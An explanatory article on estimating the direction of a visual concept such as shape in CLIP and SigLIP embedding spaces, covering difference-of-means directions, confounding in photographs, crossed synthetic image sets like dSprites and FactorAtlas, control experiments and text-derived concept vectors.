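# Finding the direction of a visual concept in image-text embedding spaces with synthetic images

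## How images and words share one space, and what a direction in it means

CLIP and SigLIP are neural networks that turn images and sentences into vectors, lists of several hundred numbers, in a shared space called the joint embedding space. OpenAI published CLIP in 2021, and Google DeepMind published SigLIP in 2023. The vector for an image or a sentence is its embedding, and a picture's embedding lies closer to that of a sentence describing it than to those of other sentences. People use these models to search photographs by description and to sort images into classes named in words. A more basic question is whether a visual property such as shape has its own direction in the space, so that replacing a cube with a cone moves the embedding the same way whatever the color, lighting or background.

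### Two encoders

Each model has two encoders, one network that turns images into vectors and another that does the same for text. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) tried two kinds of image encoder for CLIP: ResNets, which are convolutional networks, and Vision Transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Their text encoder is a Transformer, the architecture that language models use. The two encoders can produce vectors of different sizes, so each has a learned matrix that maps its output into the joint space, which has 512 dimensions in the CLIP model ViT-B/32.

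The model learns to connect a picture of a cube with the word "cube" through training, since nothing in this design connects them. Radford and colleagues collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet and trained the model on them in batches of 32,768 pairs.

Before comparing two embeddings, both models divide each one by its length. If f(I) is the image encoder's output and g(T) is the text encoder's, the normalized vectors are x = f(I)/‖f(I)‖ and y = g(T)/‖g(T)‖. These vectors lie on a sphere of radius one, and their inner product x·y equals the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle, and −1 for opposite directions. The squared distance between them is 2(1 − x·y), so ranking by distance and ranking by cosine give the same order. Normalization discards the length, which carries some information. Levi and Gilboa (2025),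 in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, examined CLIP's vectors before normalization and found that the longest ones belong to unusual captions, such as "I am not sure what this image is".

### What the two losses reward

Training adjusts both encoders to lower a number, the loss, that measures how badly the model matches images with texts. For a batch of N pairs, CLIP's softmax loss is

L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(t xᵢ·yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(t xᵢ·yⱼ) ) + log( exp(t xᵢ·yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(t xⱼ·yᵢ) ) ]

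where t is a learned scale. In words, every image faces a multiple-choice test over the N captions in the batch, and every caption faces one over the N images. The loss falls when the true partner outscores its rivals. Only the lead counts: adding the same constant to every inner product multiplies the top and bottom of each fraction equally and changes nothing. The scale makes small leads matter a great deal. CLIP's t ended training at 100, and at that value a lead of 0.05 in cosine multiplies the odds in favor of the true caption over a rival by e⁵, or about 148.

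SigLIP replaces the multiple-choice test with separate yes-or-no questions. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, train with

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ log σ( zᵢⱼ (t xᵢ·yⱼ + b) ),  σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ)

where zᵢⱼ is +1 if image i and text j belong together and −1 if they do not, and b is a learned bias. (The sign of b follows their pseudocode; their printed equation reverses it.) A matching pair lowers the loss by having a high inner product and a mismatched pair by having a low one, and no pair's term depends on what the rest of the batch scored. Since almost all pairings in a batch are mismatches, Zhai and colleagues start b at −10 and t at 10. A pair at right angles then begins with a match probability of about 0.00005, which is close to the true rate of one in 32,768 for a batch of CLIP's size. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025), in *SigLIP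 2*, later introduced a multilingual successor family with a broader training recipe.

In *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2025) proved that if t and b can change, the sigmoid loss can reach zero exactly when one threshold separates every matching pair in the data from every mismatched one. For the image-to-text half of the softmax loss, a separate threshold for each image is enough. In the ideal case, which real models only approach, an inner product of 0.1 should therefore mean the same thing for every image in SigLIP, but in CLIP it might indicate a good match for one photograph and a poor one for another.

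Both losses require only a sufficient margin, so an image and its caption need not have the same embedding. This allows the modality gap, a separation between the regions that image and text embeddings occupy in the shared space, which *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) first described. Neither loss has a term for shape, so shape affects training only to the extent that it helps match texts to images, and people who caption a photograph of a traffic cone seldom describe its shape.

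### Subtracting the shared mean

Embeddings do not spread evenly around the origin. If they did, two unrelated ones would have a cosine near zero on average. Liang and colleagues embedded 5,000 captioned photographs from MS-COCO with a CLIP model and computed the cosine between every pair of images and every pair of captions. The average was 0.47 for images and 0.51 for captions, and even the least similar pairs were slightly above zero.

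The cause is that all images share one large component and all texts share another. Levi and Gilboa found that the distance from the origin to the center of each cloud is 0.94 times the cloud's spread for images and 1.03 times for texts. They also found that the cosine between an embedding and its modality's mean has a correlation of 0.9998 with the average cosine between that embedding and all the others. A raw cosine therefore largely reflects how typical the two items are, and two class averages can look nearly parallel even when the classes have little in common.

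Subtracting the mean removes the shared component. Each modality usually has its own mean, and the vectors are rescaled to length one after the subtraction. For example, *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) centers concept words on the mean of the 13,000 most frequent words in MS-COCO captions and images on the mean of the image set under study. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) gets a similar effect by leaving out the first singular vector, the axis along which the uncentered data are largest. The centered vectors depend on which words and images went into the mean, so they differ somewhat between studies that use different collections.

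Some calculations do not need centering. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) points out that centering does not change the difference between two means within one modality, because it subtracts the same constant from both. Centering therefore affects a comparison between the embedding for the word "cube" and the average cube image, but not a comparison between "cube minus cone" in words and "cube minus cone" in images.

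### From a difference of means to a score

A concept direction is a unit vector d along which embeddings move when one visual concept changes. For a concept with two values, the simplest estimate takes the mean embedding of the images with each value, subtracts one from the other, and divides by the length of the result:

d = (μ_cube − μ_cone) / ‖μ_cube − μ_cone‖

The projection score of any embedding e is its inner product with that direction, s = ⟨e, d⟩. It measures how far e extends along d, with positive values toward cubes and negative values toward cones.

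Suppose the space had three dimensions, the cube images averaged (0.8, 0.5, 0.1) and the cone images averaged (0.8, 0.2, −0.3). The difference is (0, 0.3, 0.4), its length is 0.5, and so d = (0, 0.6, 0.8). For a new image with e = (0.8, 0.6, 0),

s = 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.36

The cube average scores 0.38 and the cone average −0.12, so their midpoint is 0.13 and the new image is well on the cube side. The raw cosine between the two averages is 0.85 because both have 0.8 in the first coordinate, but that coordinate contributes nothing to d. Subtracting the midpoint of the averages from every embedding, without rescaling afterwards, lowers every score by 0.13 and doesn't change the order of the images.

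A score captures very little of an embedding. Any embedding e is the sum of a part along d and a remainder at right angles to it, e = s d + e⊥, where s is the score. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) applies this decomposition to the direction separating images from texts. In the example, the part along d accounts for 0.36², or 13 percent, of the squared length. The other 87 percent may hold color, background, or more information about shape.

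Cohen, Fetaya and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference*, applied this method to the distinction between real objects and look-alikes such as toys, statues and drawings. They gathered about 1,200 images in 16 categories, computed the difference between the look-alike mean and the real mean in each category, and averaged these differences. To classify the images in one category, they used only the differences from the other 15 and predicted "look-alike" when the score reached 0.22. This classified 87.8 percent of images correctly, compared with 81 percent for the best pair of text prompts and a little under 60 percent for calling everything a look-alike. The 87.8 percent somewhat overstates the method's accuracy because 0.22 was the best of several thresholds they tried. The prompts had the same advantage, since they were the best of several wordings.

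That result is convincing because d was computed without the category under test. Any two groups of images with different means yield a direction, even Monday's uploads and Tuesday's. Computing d therefore shows nothing about the model unless d also sorts images that were not used to compute it.

When a concept has many values, researchers often measure each value against the average of all of them. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) defines the visual direction of a class as that class's mean minus the mean over 1,000 classes. Such a direction depends on the alternatives, so measuring "cone" against cubes gives a different direction from measuring it against everything else.

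### The linear representation hypothesis

All this assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form, in which every feature has a direction, from a weak form, in which some do. The strong form has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which language models place on a circle. The weak form is hard to refute because it allows for features that have no direction.

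Lee and colleagues propose making the claim testable by specifying the model, the place in the model, the feature and the dataset. A feature then counts as linearly represented if a linear function of the embedding predicts its value on that dataset with an average error below a stated tolerance. For cube versus cone, the projection score with a threshold is such a predictor. The result can depend on how the feature is defined. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear predictors of whether a square held a black or a white piece reached 62 to 75 percent accuracy, but predictors of "mine" versus "yours" reached 99 percent. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) also treats the hypothesis as a family of claims rather than a single claim.

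Being able to read a feature off an embedding also doesn't show that the model uses it. Showing that requires intervening, such as by shifting an embedding along d and checking whether the output changes to match. Most of the evidence about shape directions concerns whether shape can be read off the embedding. Cubes could score high even if the model hardly uses cubeness to match images to captions.

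There is fair evidence that the embedding spaces of these models have some kind of linear structure. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and one other model. These networks rebuild each embedding as a sum of a few learned directions. For SigLIP 2, 512 of the 4,096 learned directions accounted for about 99 percent of the activation. Those 512 were similar from run to run, with an average similarity of 0.92, but the rarely used directions were not. However, an autoencoder learns whatever directions rebuild the data well, and these may not include a separate direction for shape.

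A concept that varies along a single direction is a special case. The embeddings of two shapes differ along one line, but those of three shapes form a triangle, which generally needs a plane. *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (Trager, Perera et al., 2023) shows that a factor with n values spans up to n − 1 dimensions when each embedding is exactly the sum of one vector for each factor's value. The smallest subspace containing the variation due to one concept is its concept subspace. Looking for "the shape direction" assumes that this subspace is a line, or that one line in it matters far more than the rest.

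### Three views, and the trouble with photographs

Researchers hold three views of where a concept direction comes from. Some think that because training ties images to texts, the difference between the embeddings of opposed words or captions, such as "cube" and "cone", gives the direction along which the images differ. Others think the direction must come from images that differ in the concept, because only these show how the image encoder separates the concept's values, and the direction computed from words may be different. A third view is that a concept such as shape needs several dimensions, so any single direction, from words or from images, captures only part of it.

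Photographs alone are not enough to decide between these views, because shape rarely changes by itself in them. Cones in web images are often orange and stand on roads, while cubes are often dice or ice. The difference between their mean embeddings therefore mixes shape with color, material and setting in unknown amounts. If a direction computed from words differs from it, the words may have missed the concept, or they may have captured shape while the photographs also captured the setting. If the two directions agree, both may include the setting, since captions mention roads too. And if the variation spans several dimensions, some of them may reflect color. Cohen and colleagues reduced the problem by choosing look-alikes in varied materials, colors, viewpoints and lighting, but selecting images by hand does not measure how much of this mixing remains. Separating the explanations requires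 pairs of images in which only the shape changes, and collections of photographs contain very few of those.

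## How synthetic images isolate one visual concept

Drawing or rendering images, instead of collecting photographs, lets researchers choose how two groups of images can differ. This choice determines what the difference between the groups' mean embeddings can capture. A small example with invented numbers shows how much the choice matters.

Suppose an encoder turned each picture into three numbers. The first is +1 for a square and −1 for a circle, the second is +1 for red and −1 for blue, and the third is always 2, standing in for the large component that all images share. (Real embeddings would have length one, but leaving these as they are keeps the arithmetic simple.)

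With all four pictures, the squares average (1, 0, 2) and the circles average (−1, 0, 2). The difference is (2, 0, 0), which lies along the shape axis. Without the blue square and the red circle, every square is red and every circle is blue, and the difference becomes (2, 2, 0). Its cosine with the shape axis is 2/√8, or about 0.71, so it points halfway between the shape and color axes.

| Picture | Embedding | Score with all four pictures | Score with red squares and blue circles only |
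|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | (1, 1, 2) | 1 | 1.41 |
| Blue square | (1, −1, 2) | 1 | 0 |
| Red circle | (−1, 1, 2) | −1 | 0 |
| Blue circle | (−1, −1, 2) | −1 | −1.41 |

The mixed direction separates red squares from blue circles perfectly, and by a wider margin than the correct direction does. It would also separate new images of them, so testing a direction on new images is not enough if they have the same correlation as the old ones. The error shows up only on the blue square and the red circle, because the mixed direction gives both a score of zero.

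Correlations in photographs are seldom this complete. If 60 percent of the squares and 40 percent of the circles were red, the difference would be (2, 0.4, 0), and its cosine with the shape direction would be 0.98, which most people would accept. But the error also depends on how far color moves an embedding. If color moved it three times as far as shape, the same 60/40 imbalance would give (2, 1.2, 0) and a cosine of 0.86, and the complete correlation would give a cosine of 0.32. Nobody knows these ratios before running the experiment, so roughly balancing the colors may not be enough.

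### Crossing a factor or holding it still

A fully crossed design removes the gamble. In such a set, every value of each factor, meaning each property that the experimenter controls, occurs with every combination of the others. Each cube then has a partner cone with the same color, lighting and background, and the difference of means equals the average difference within these pairs:

μ_cube − μ_cone = (1/M) Σₘ [ e(cube, m) − e(cone, m) ]

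Here m indexes the M combinations of attributes other than shape. Anything that adds the same vector to both embeddings in a pair cancels when one is subtracted from the other. This follows from arithmetic and requires no assumptions about the network.

The average can still hide variation among the pair differences. For example, if going from circle to square moves red objects by (2, 1, 0) and blue objects by (2, −1, 0), the average is (2, 0, 0), but no pair moves in that direction. The individual differences are therefore worth examining along with their average.

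Holding a factor constant also prevents it from mixing with shape and requires no extra images, but the result then applies only to, say, grey objects on white. Crossing the factor with the others supports a broader claim, but a factor with ten values makes the set ten times as large. Each image set that researchers use crosses some factors and holds others constant.

### Flat drawings, photographed objects and rendered animals

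The simplest set, *dSprites*, contains flat drawings of white squares, ellipses and hearts. Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017) generated it to test whether learning methods can separate the independent properties of an image without labels. *Is Disentanglement all you need?* (2021) lists the values of each property: three shapes, six sizes, 40 rotations, 32 horizontal and 32 vertical positions, and one color. Every combination occurs exactly once, which makes 737,280 images of 64 by 64 pixels.

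The original set has only one color, so it can't be used to test whether a shape direction holds when the color changes. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, therefore added ten colors. They also reduced the positions to ten along each axis and kept ten rotations within the first quarter turn, which left 180,000 images. The rotation limit makes sense for squares, which look the same after a quarter turn, so a full circle of rotations would give identical images different labels.

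The experimenter controls nearly everything in a dSprites image, which has no depth, shading, texture or scenery. A direction found with these images has therefore not been tested against any of those features. The images also look little like the captioned web images CLIP was trained on, so if a model fails on them, the unfamiliar style may be the cause. A related dataset, 3D Shapes, adds some depth by rendering a solid object in a simple room. Its six separate factors are floor hue, wall hue, object hue, size, shape and orientation.

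The version of MPI3D that Uselis and colleagues used consists of photographs of real objects, with six object shapes, six object colors, two sizes, three camera heights and three background colors. They cut the 40 horizontal and 40 vertical positions to ten each and kept 64,800 images. The photographs include real shadows, reflections and camera noise while keeping the crossed design, which is hard to achieve any other way. Lighting is not among the seven factors, so the set can't be used to test whether a shape direction still holds when the lighting changes.

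PUG-Animal contains 39,168 photorealistic images of 68 animals on 64 backgrounds, at three sizes and with three surface textures. The same researchers fixed the camera angle and dropped each animal's default texture. Keeping it would presumably have tied one texture value to the animal's identity, since default coats differ between animals. The animal itself is the factor closest to shape, but it matches shape only loosely. Two animals differ in outline, posture and proportions, and also in what people call them, so the direction between their embeddings may reflect the kind of animal as much as its form.

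### Outlines without names and objects without surfaces

One way to keep an object's identity out of the comparison is to use shapes that have no name. In *What does Kiki look like?*, Verhoef, Shahrasbi and Kouwenhoven (2024) used such shapes to study the bouba-kiki effect, people's tendency to call a jagged figure "kiki" and a rounded one "bouba". They placed ten points at random inside a circle and joined them in a closed path, using smooth curves for one group of figures and straight lines for the other. They borrowed the idea from experiments on people, which had used random figures because hand-picked ones might reflect the experimenter's expectations. They also included hand-made pairs from older studies, some line drawings and some white shapes on black.

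The two groups are designed to differ only in contour, which is either curved or jagged. Elongation, overall size and the number of bumps vary at random. If each set of ten points is used to draw one figure of each kind, the two figures nearly match in these properties. If the groups use different points, they match only on average, and a dozen figures per group may be too few for the averages to match. Even two figures drawn from the same points usually differ in area, because a smooth curve through the points bulges beyond the straight lines between them.

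In *Do Vision-Language Models Agree on the Affective Qualities of Shape?*, Bux, Rios and colleagues (2026) isolated shape by rendering 4,950 chairs, lamps, bottles, cars and other objects in the same matte grey on white. The objects came from ShapeNet, a large library of 3D models. They were studying words such as "luxurious" and "cheap", which a model might otherwise connect with dark glossy surfaces or colorful plastic. They rendered each object from eight fixed viewpoints, four at 15 degrees above the horizontal and four at 35 degrees, with the second four turned 45 degrees relative to the first. They then averaged the eight embeddings and rescaled the result to length one, which gives one vector per object that depends less on any single view.

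Color, material and background cannot explain a difference between two of these objects, but the set has no shape factor with fixed values. The chairs differ in their legs, backs, armrests and proportions all at once, and no two differ in only one respect. A researcher can rank the chairs along a direction obtained elsewhere, such as from the words "tall" and "short", but cannot compute a clean direction for "tall" from the images. Bux and colleagues also scaled each object according to its most distant point, which preserves its proportions but makes a long thin object cover less of the picture than a compact one.

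### Asking a diffusion model for the images

Rendering requires 3D models and some skill. A shortcut is to describe the wanted images to a diffusion model, which generates images from text. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2023) did this with DeepFloyd in *Language-Informed Visual Concept Learning*. They combined categories with colors, materials, styles or seasons in prompts such as "a photo of an apple which is red in color", and collected an average of 669 images for each of five subjects, including fruit, furniture and clothing.

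The generated images may not cover every combination of factors even when the prompts do. The generator could fail on unusual pairings such as "red banana", even after the researchers reworded the prompt, so they didn't treat the prompts as reliable descriptions of the images. These failures occur on the rare combinations, like the blue squares and red circles in the opening example, so the set loses the images that would have separated the two factors.

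Newer generators may follow such prompts more often, but a prompt still controls only the attributes it specifies. If a prompt specifies only a cone, the background, lighting, viewpoint and size depend on the generator, which was trained on captioned web images and may place the cone on a road. This can reintroduce the correlations that made photographs unsuitable. Generated images are useful for variety and realism, and someone who checks every image can discard the failures, but each discarded image leaves a combination of attributes missing from the crossed set.

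### FactorAtlas, a set built for this purpose

FactorAtlas comes closest to the image set needed for this question. *Seeing Is Not Addressing* (Jeon, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced it to compare how well CLIP-like models separate visual properties in images with how well words retrieve them. Its eight shapes are the cube, sphere, cylinder, cone, torus (a ring), pyramid, triangular prism and octahedron. Each shape comes in every combination of 12 hues and 10 surface patterns, such as striped, dotted and marbled, which makes 960 different objects.

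Every object appears in the same 24 settings. Each setting combines one of 12 contexts with one of two random seeds for the renderer, and determines the nuisance variation in pose, viewpoint, lighting, background, roughness and the general look of the material. The camera sits anywhere from about 8 to 56 degrees above the horizontal, the object can tilt by about 41 degrees either way and turn through a full circle, and three lights change at random. In total there are 8 × 12 × 10 × 24 = 23,040 images, with 2,880 of each shape.

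Jeon and colleagues divide the images by context, so that a scene used for one purpose does not return for another:

| Purpose | Contexts | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating the directions | 4 | 7,680 |
| Tuning any adjustable setting | 2 | 3,840 |
| Testing | 6 | 11,520 |

Both seeds of a context stay in the same part. The researchers choose all adjustable settings on the tuning part and fix them before using the test images, which avoids the overstatement that came with Cohen and colleagues' threshold. Hue and pattern remain fully crossed within each part, so the cube mean and the cone mean always average over the same mixture of hues, patterns and scenes.

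For pattern, the set also varies the strength of the concept. The researchers blend each patterned image with a plain rendering of the same object in the same scene, in seven steps from full pattern to none, and recompute the directions at each step. The new directions still have an average cosine of 0.83 with the full-strength ones when a tenth of the pattern is left, and zero when none is left.

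Blending works for pattern because the two images line up point by point. Blending a cube with a cone would show both shapes overlaid rather than a shape halfway between them. Shape has to be changed gradually in the 3D model before rendering, for example by rounding a cube's edges until it becomes a sphere.

### Controls and the errors they rule out

Crossing removes confounding between the listed factors, but a direction can still seem more general than it is. Four contexts with two seeds each show every object in only eight arrangements of pose and light. If the cube happened to stand on a corner in most of them, d might capture a six-sided outline and still sort other images from those contexts very well. Testing on held-out nuisance contexts avoids mistaking a direction that fits only a few views for a general shape direction. Jeon and colleagues also repeated their analysis with 24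 different divisions of the settings to check that they had not picked a lucky one, and the results hardly changed.

A separate test uses unseen combinations of factors to check whether a direction depends on how shape looks together with particular colors and patterns, as in the example where red and blue objects moved differently. For shape, Jeon and colleagues estimate directions from some pairings of hue and pattern and test them on other pairings, while every hue, pattern and scene occurs in both sets. A direction therefore cannot succeed just because the same pairing, such as red with stripes, was used to estimate it. Uselis and colleagues use a harder test, training a linear classifier for each factor on a tenth of all combinations and testing it on combinations outside that tenth.

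Cubes and cones will separate to some extent along almost any direction in the embedding space. Measuring this separation along a set of random directions gives a baseline, so that a modest accuracy isn't mistaken for evidence of a shape direction. Random directions are a weaker control for testing whether several models agree. Bux and colleagues drew random directions separately in each of six models and found an average rank correlation of −0.003 between the resulting orderings. The average was bound to be near zero, because a random direction is as likely as its exact opposite, which reverses the ordering.

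Unrelated word pairs set a more demanding baseline for directions that come from text. Bux and colleagues subtracted the embedding of "quiet" from that of "loud", did the same for 19 other pairs that have nothing to do with grey objects, and ranked the objects along each resulting direction. The average correlation between the models' rankings was 0.14, so agreement at that level is no sign that models share a concept of shape. The study also used pairs such as "tall" and "short" as positive controls. If even "tall" produced no agreement, the fault would probably lie in the images or the method, and a poor result for "elegant" would be little evidence that the models lack a shared concept of elegance.

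Swapping directions is a useful check when they come from images. Jeon and colleagues gave each shape, hue or pattern the direction for another value of the same factor, and retrieval became much worse. This rules out the explanation that any direction computed from these images would have helped.

A researcher can compare the model under study with an untrained network that has the same architecture but random weights. Images of a square in similar positions share many pixels, and even a random network will map similar pixels to similar vectors. Without this comparison, the researcher could credit training on images and captions with structure that was already in the pictures. Uselis and colleagues measured how much of the variation in the embeddings they could explain by modeling each embedding as a sum of vectors, one for each factor value. Trained models scored roughly 0.4 to 0.6 and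 a randomly initialized CLIP-type model scored 0.12 to 0.42, depending on the image set.

Removing the concept from the images tests the procedure. At the last step of the FactorAtlas blend, images labeled "striped", "dotted" and "marbled" are identical plain pictures. Retrieval fell to 0.10, the chance level for ten patterns. If it had stayed higher, the labels or a leak between parts of the set would have been producing the result, and the same leak could have inflated every other number.

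Two models may rank objects differently because they represent shape differently, or because eight views are too few to give either model a stable ranking. To check for this noise, Bux and colleagues split the views into two groups of four and compared the two rankings within each model. The estimated reliability of the full eight-view ranking averaged 0.76, ranging from 0.61 for bookshelves to 0.89 for jars. Measurement noise therefore explains part of the low agreement between models on bookshelves.

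### Building a shape set

Someone with a free 3D program and a copy of CLIP could build a small version of such a set. The sizes below are examples chosen to keep the rendering manageable.

1. **Choose the shapes and a rule for size.** Take a cube, a sphere, a cone and a cylinder. A cube and a sphere cannot have both the same width and the same volume, so pick one rule, apply it to all four, and render a few extra images under the other rule to see whether the scores change.

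2. **Decide what to cross and what to freeze.** Six colors and four materials give 24 surfaces. Write down whatever stays constant, such as the number of objects in the picture, since the result will not extend beyond it.

3. **Make 12 scenes.** Each fixes a camera position, an object pose, the lights and a background. Put every shape with every surface into every scene without changing anything else. This makes 4 × 24 × 12 = 1,152 images.

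4. **Look at them.** A cone seen from directly below and a cylinder seen from the end both look like a disk. If one shape is unrecognizable in a scene, replace the scene for all four shapes, because deleting the single bad image would break the crossing.

5. **Divide the scenes before computing anything.** With four scenes for estimation, two for tuning and six for testing, the parts hold 384, 192 and 576 images.

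6. **Compute the direction.** Prepare the images as the model's documentation specifies, embed them and scale each vector to length one. Take d from the difference between the means of the 96 cubes and the 96 cones in the estimation scenes. Then compute the cosine between d and each of the 96 cube-minus-cone pairs. If these cosines vary widely, the average is hiding something, and sorting them by color, material and scene will often show what.

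7. **Set the threshold on the tuning scenes and test once.** Changing d or the threshold after seeing the test scores turns the test scenes into more tuning scenes.

8. **Repeat with unseen surfaces.** Use all 12 scenes this time, but divide the 24 surfaces into groups of 12, 6 and 6, with every color and every material in each group.

9. **Run the controls.** Score the test images along a thousand random directions, and repeat the whole procedure with an untrained copy of the network. Then render spheres in place of both the cubes and the cones while keeping the old labels. The means should now coincide, and any remaining difference points to a mistake in the files or the code. If words will supply a direction too, add unrelated word pairs.

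10. **Change the source of the images.** The stable results that Jeon and colleagues obtained across different divisions of their scenes apply to one renderer, as they point out themselves. Photograph a few painted wooden blocks, or render the same shapes in another program, and score the new images with the old d and the old threshold.

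## The view that words fix the direction

Subtracting the embedding of "angular" from the embedding of "round" and scaling the result to length one gives a direction for roundness without any images. Nobody has to render a scene or balance the colors, and the direction has a name from the start. When a direction is computed from two sets of images, somebody still has to work out which difference between the sets it reflects. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* takes its concept vectors from text partly because each needs only a pass through the text encoder and no labeled data. Text also works for concepts that are hard to isolate in a picture. It would be very hard to render chairs that differ only in elegance, but "elegant" has an embedding like any other word.

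Another argument for this view comes from how CLIP chooses between captions. When it is used to sort round things from angular ones by name, it picks "round" for an image embedding x if x·t_round > x·t_angular, where t is the embedding of each word. This is the same as x·(t_round − t_angular) > 0. The difference between the two text embeddings is therefore the direction that decides the choice, and shifting an image embedding at right angles to it doesn't change the result.

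### From word vectors to images

The method is older than CLIP. Language researchers had already represented each word as a vector computed from the words that tend to appear near it. Some relations between words corresponded to differences between these vectors. For example, the difference from "man" to "woman" was roughly the same as the difference from "king" to "queen".

*Semantic projection* (2018) applied the idea to properties that come in degrees. It draws a line between the vectors of opposite words, such as "small" and "large", and measures where the nouns in a category fall along it. These positions approximated people's ratings of the same things for a range of everyday categories and properties. The method worked in every category tested for some properties, such as danger, but only in some categories for intelligence.

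Text alone contains a good deal of information about how things look, so an axis can put "mouse" and "elephant" in the right order without using any images. Ordering words correctly is therefore no evidence that the axis will order images correctly.

In image-text models, the axis still comes from two words, but the vectors projected onto it are image embeddings instead of noun embeddings. Bux and colleagues built their adjective axes this way. They cite earlier work that edited images using differences between text embeddings and rated photographs using pairs of opposed prompts.

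### What subtracting the opposite removes

Written out, the direction is

d = (t_round − t_angular) / ‖t_round − t_angular‖

and images get projection scores on it as on any other direction.

The subtraction matters because it removes the large component that all text embeddings share. Suppose embeddings had two numbers, with "round" at (0.9, 0.4), "angular" at (0.9, −0.4), a ball's image at (0.2, 0.3) and a crate's at (0.5, −0.3). The inner product with "round" alone is 0.30 for the ball and 0.33 for the crate, so the crate ranks as rounder. The difference between the words is (0, 0.8), which gives d = (0, 1). The ball then scores 0.3 and the crate −0.3. When Bux and colleagues tried single adjectives without their antonyms, their models' agreement on meaningful adjectives fell close to the level for irrelevant ones.

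Subtraction also removes anything else the two words share, such as the fact that both describe a contour, but it keeps any other differences between them. "Round" can also mean a stage of a boxing match, and "angular" is a rarer word with uses in physics, so d may contain some of these differences as well as shape.

Many concepts have no opposite to subtract. In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) give the example of a tiger. They also found that antonyms are not negatives of each other in CLIP's space, so reversing the vector for "round" doesn't produce the vector for "angular". A cone has no opposite either, so the method needs a rival shape to subtract.

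### Averaging captions and adding up words

Averaging caption embeddings is an alternative for concepts without opposites. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations* uses a set of captions for each concept, averages their embeddings, then rescales and centers the result. Averaging reduces the influence of any one phrasing.

Centering leaves everything that distinguishes the concept from an average word, which is more than what distinguishes it from its opposite. A centered vector for "round" may still contain the general idea of contour, which "angular" would share. The two methods are easy to combine by averaging several synonyms for each opposite, then subtracting one average from the other.

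Bhalla and colleagues start from the image instead and look for a few words whose vectors add up to its embedding. Their vocabulary holds 10,000 single words and 5,000 two-word phrases that are common in web captions. If C is the matrix of centered word vectors and z is the centered image embedding, their method, SpLiCE, finds the weights w that minimize

‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁,  with every weight zero or positive

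The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes the total weight, which pushes most weights to zero. This typically leaves 5 to 20 words per image. Curly-coated retrievers, for example, came out as a mixture of "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". The weights can also reveal correlations in a dataset. Monarch butterflies received "lilac flowers", and nearly half of the butterfly images the researchers checked contained purple flowers.

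Each of these weights depends on the other available words as well as on the property its own word names. If "ball" already accounts for most of an image, "round" may get no weight, even though the ball is round. A projection score on a round-angular axis avoids this problem because it does not depend on the other words.

SpLiCE's reconstructions kept much of CLIP's ability to classify images, but their cosine similarity to the original embeddings was often no higher than that of reconstructions built from random vectors. Bhalla and colleagues think the missing part is information such as lighting and camera angle, which short phrases seldom express. If so, the loss wouldn't matter to someone interested only in shape. The low similarity also doesn't prove that words can't express some directions, because the method allows only a few words per image and no negative weights.

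Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, blame the different geometries of image and text embeddings and drop the demand for an exact reconstruction. Their method, GRACE, is the current form of the idea. It works in four steps:

1. Compute the cosine between the image embedding and every word in the vocabulary.
2. Multiply each cosine by a number between 0 and 1 from a small trained network, so that a crowd of synonyms doesn't swamp the result.
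3. Convert the products into positive weights that sum to one, with training that favors giving most of the weight to a few words.
4. Add up the weighted word vectors after applying a learned orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects all of them together and so preserves the angles between them.

Training pulls each rebuilt embedding closer to its own image than to others and keeps the cosines between rebuilt embeddings close to those between the originals. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, CLIP classified 62 percent of images correctly with its own embeddings, 48 percent with GRACE's and 43 percent with SpLiCE's. GRACE had an advantage because it was trained on ImageNet with a vocabulary from ImageNet captions.

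Word-based descriptions did better in a test on videos. Peirone and colleagues compared pairs of videos by their word weights and checked the results against people's judgments of similarity. The average rank correlation was 0.56 for GRACE, 0.51 for SpLiCE, and 0.52 for the underlying model's original embeddings. Reducing a video to words therefore lost little of what mattered to those judgments, and with GRACE it may have removed some irrelevant detail.

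The method still depends partly on images, though. The learned matrix in step 4 keeps the arrangement of the words relative to one another, but training on images determines where that arrangement sits in the space. The weights can also reflect what usually accompanies an object instead of how it looks. For example, the word with the highest weight for rickshaws was "tokyo".

### Using words in models that never learned any

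Many vision models have no text encoder, so there is no word vector to compare their image embeddings with. In *Text2Concept*, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues translate such a model's embeddings into CLIP's. They pass the same ImageNet photographs through both image encoders and train a single linear layer to predict CLIP's embedding from the other model's. CLIP's embedding of any text can then serve as a concept vector for the other model, with no further training.

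The translated models could sort images into categories they had never learned. Vision Transformers trained without any labels reached 85 percent accuracy when choosing among 17 broad groups. For a ResNet trained on ImageNet, the word scores for 28 attributes had an average AUC of 0.8, meaning that a random image with an attribute outscored a random image without it about 80 percent of the time. A linear classifier given only those 28 scores identified the object's class with 93.8 percent accuracy, close to the 94.5 percent that a classifier reached with the true attribute labels.

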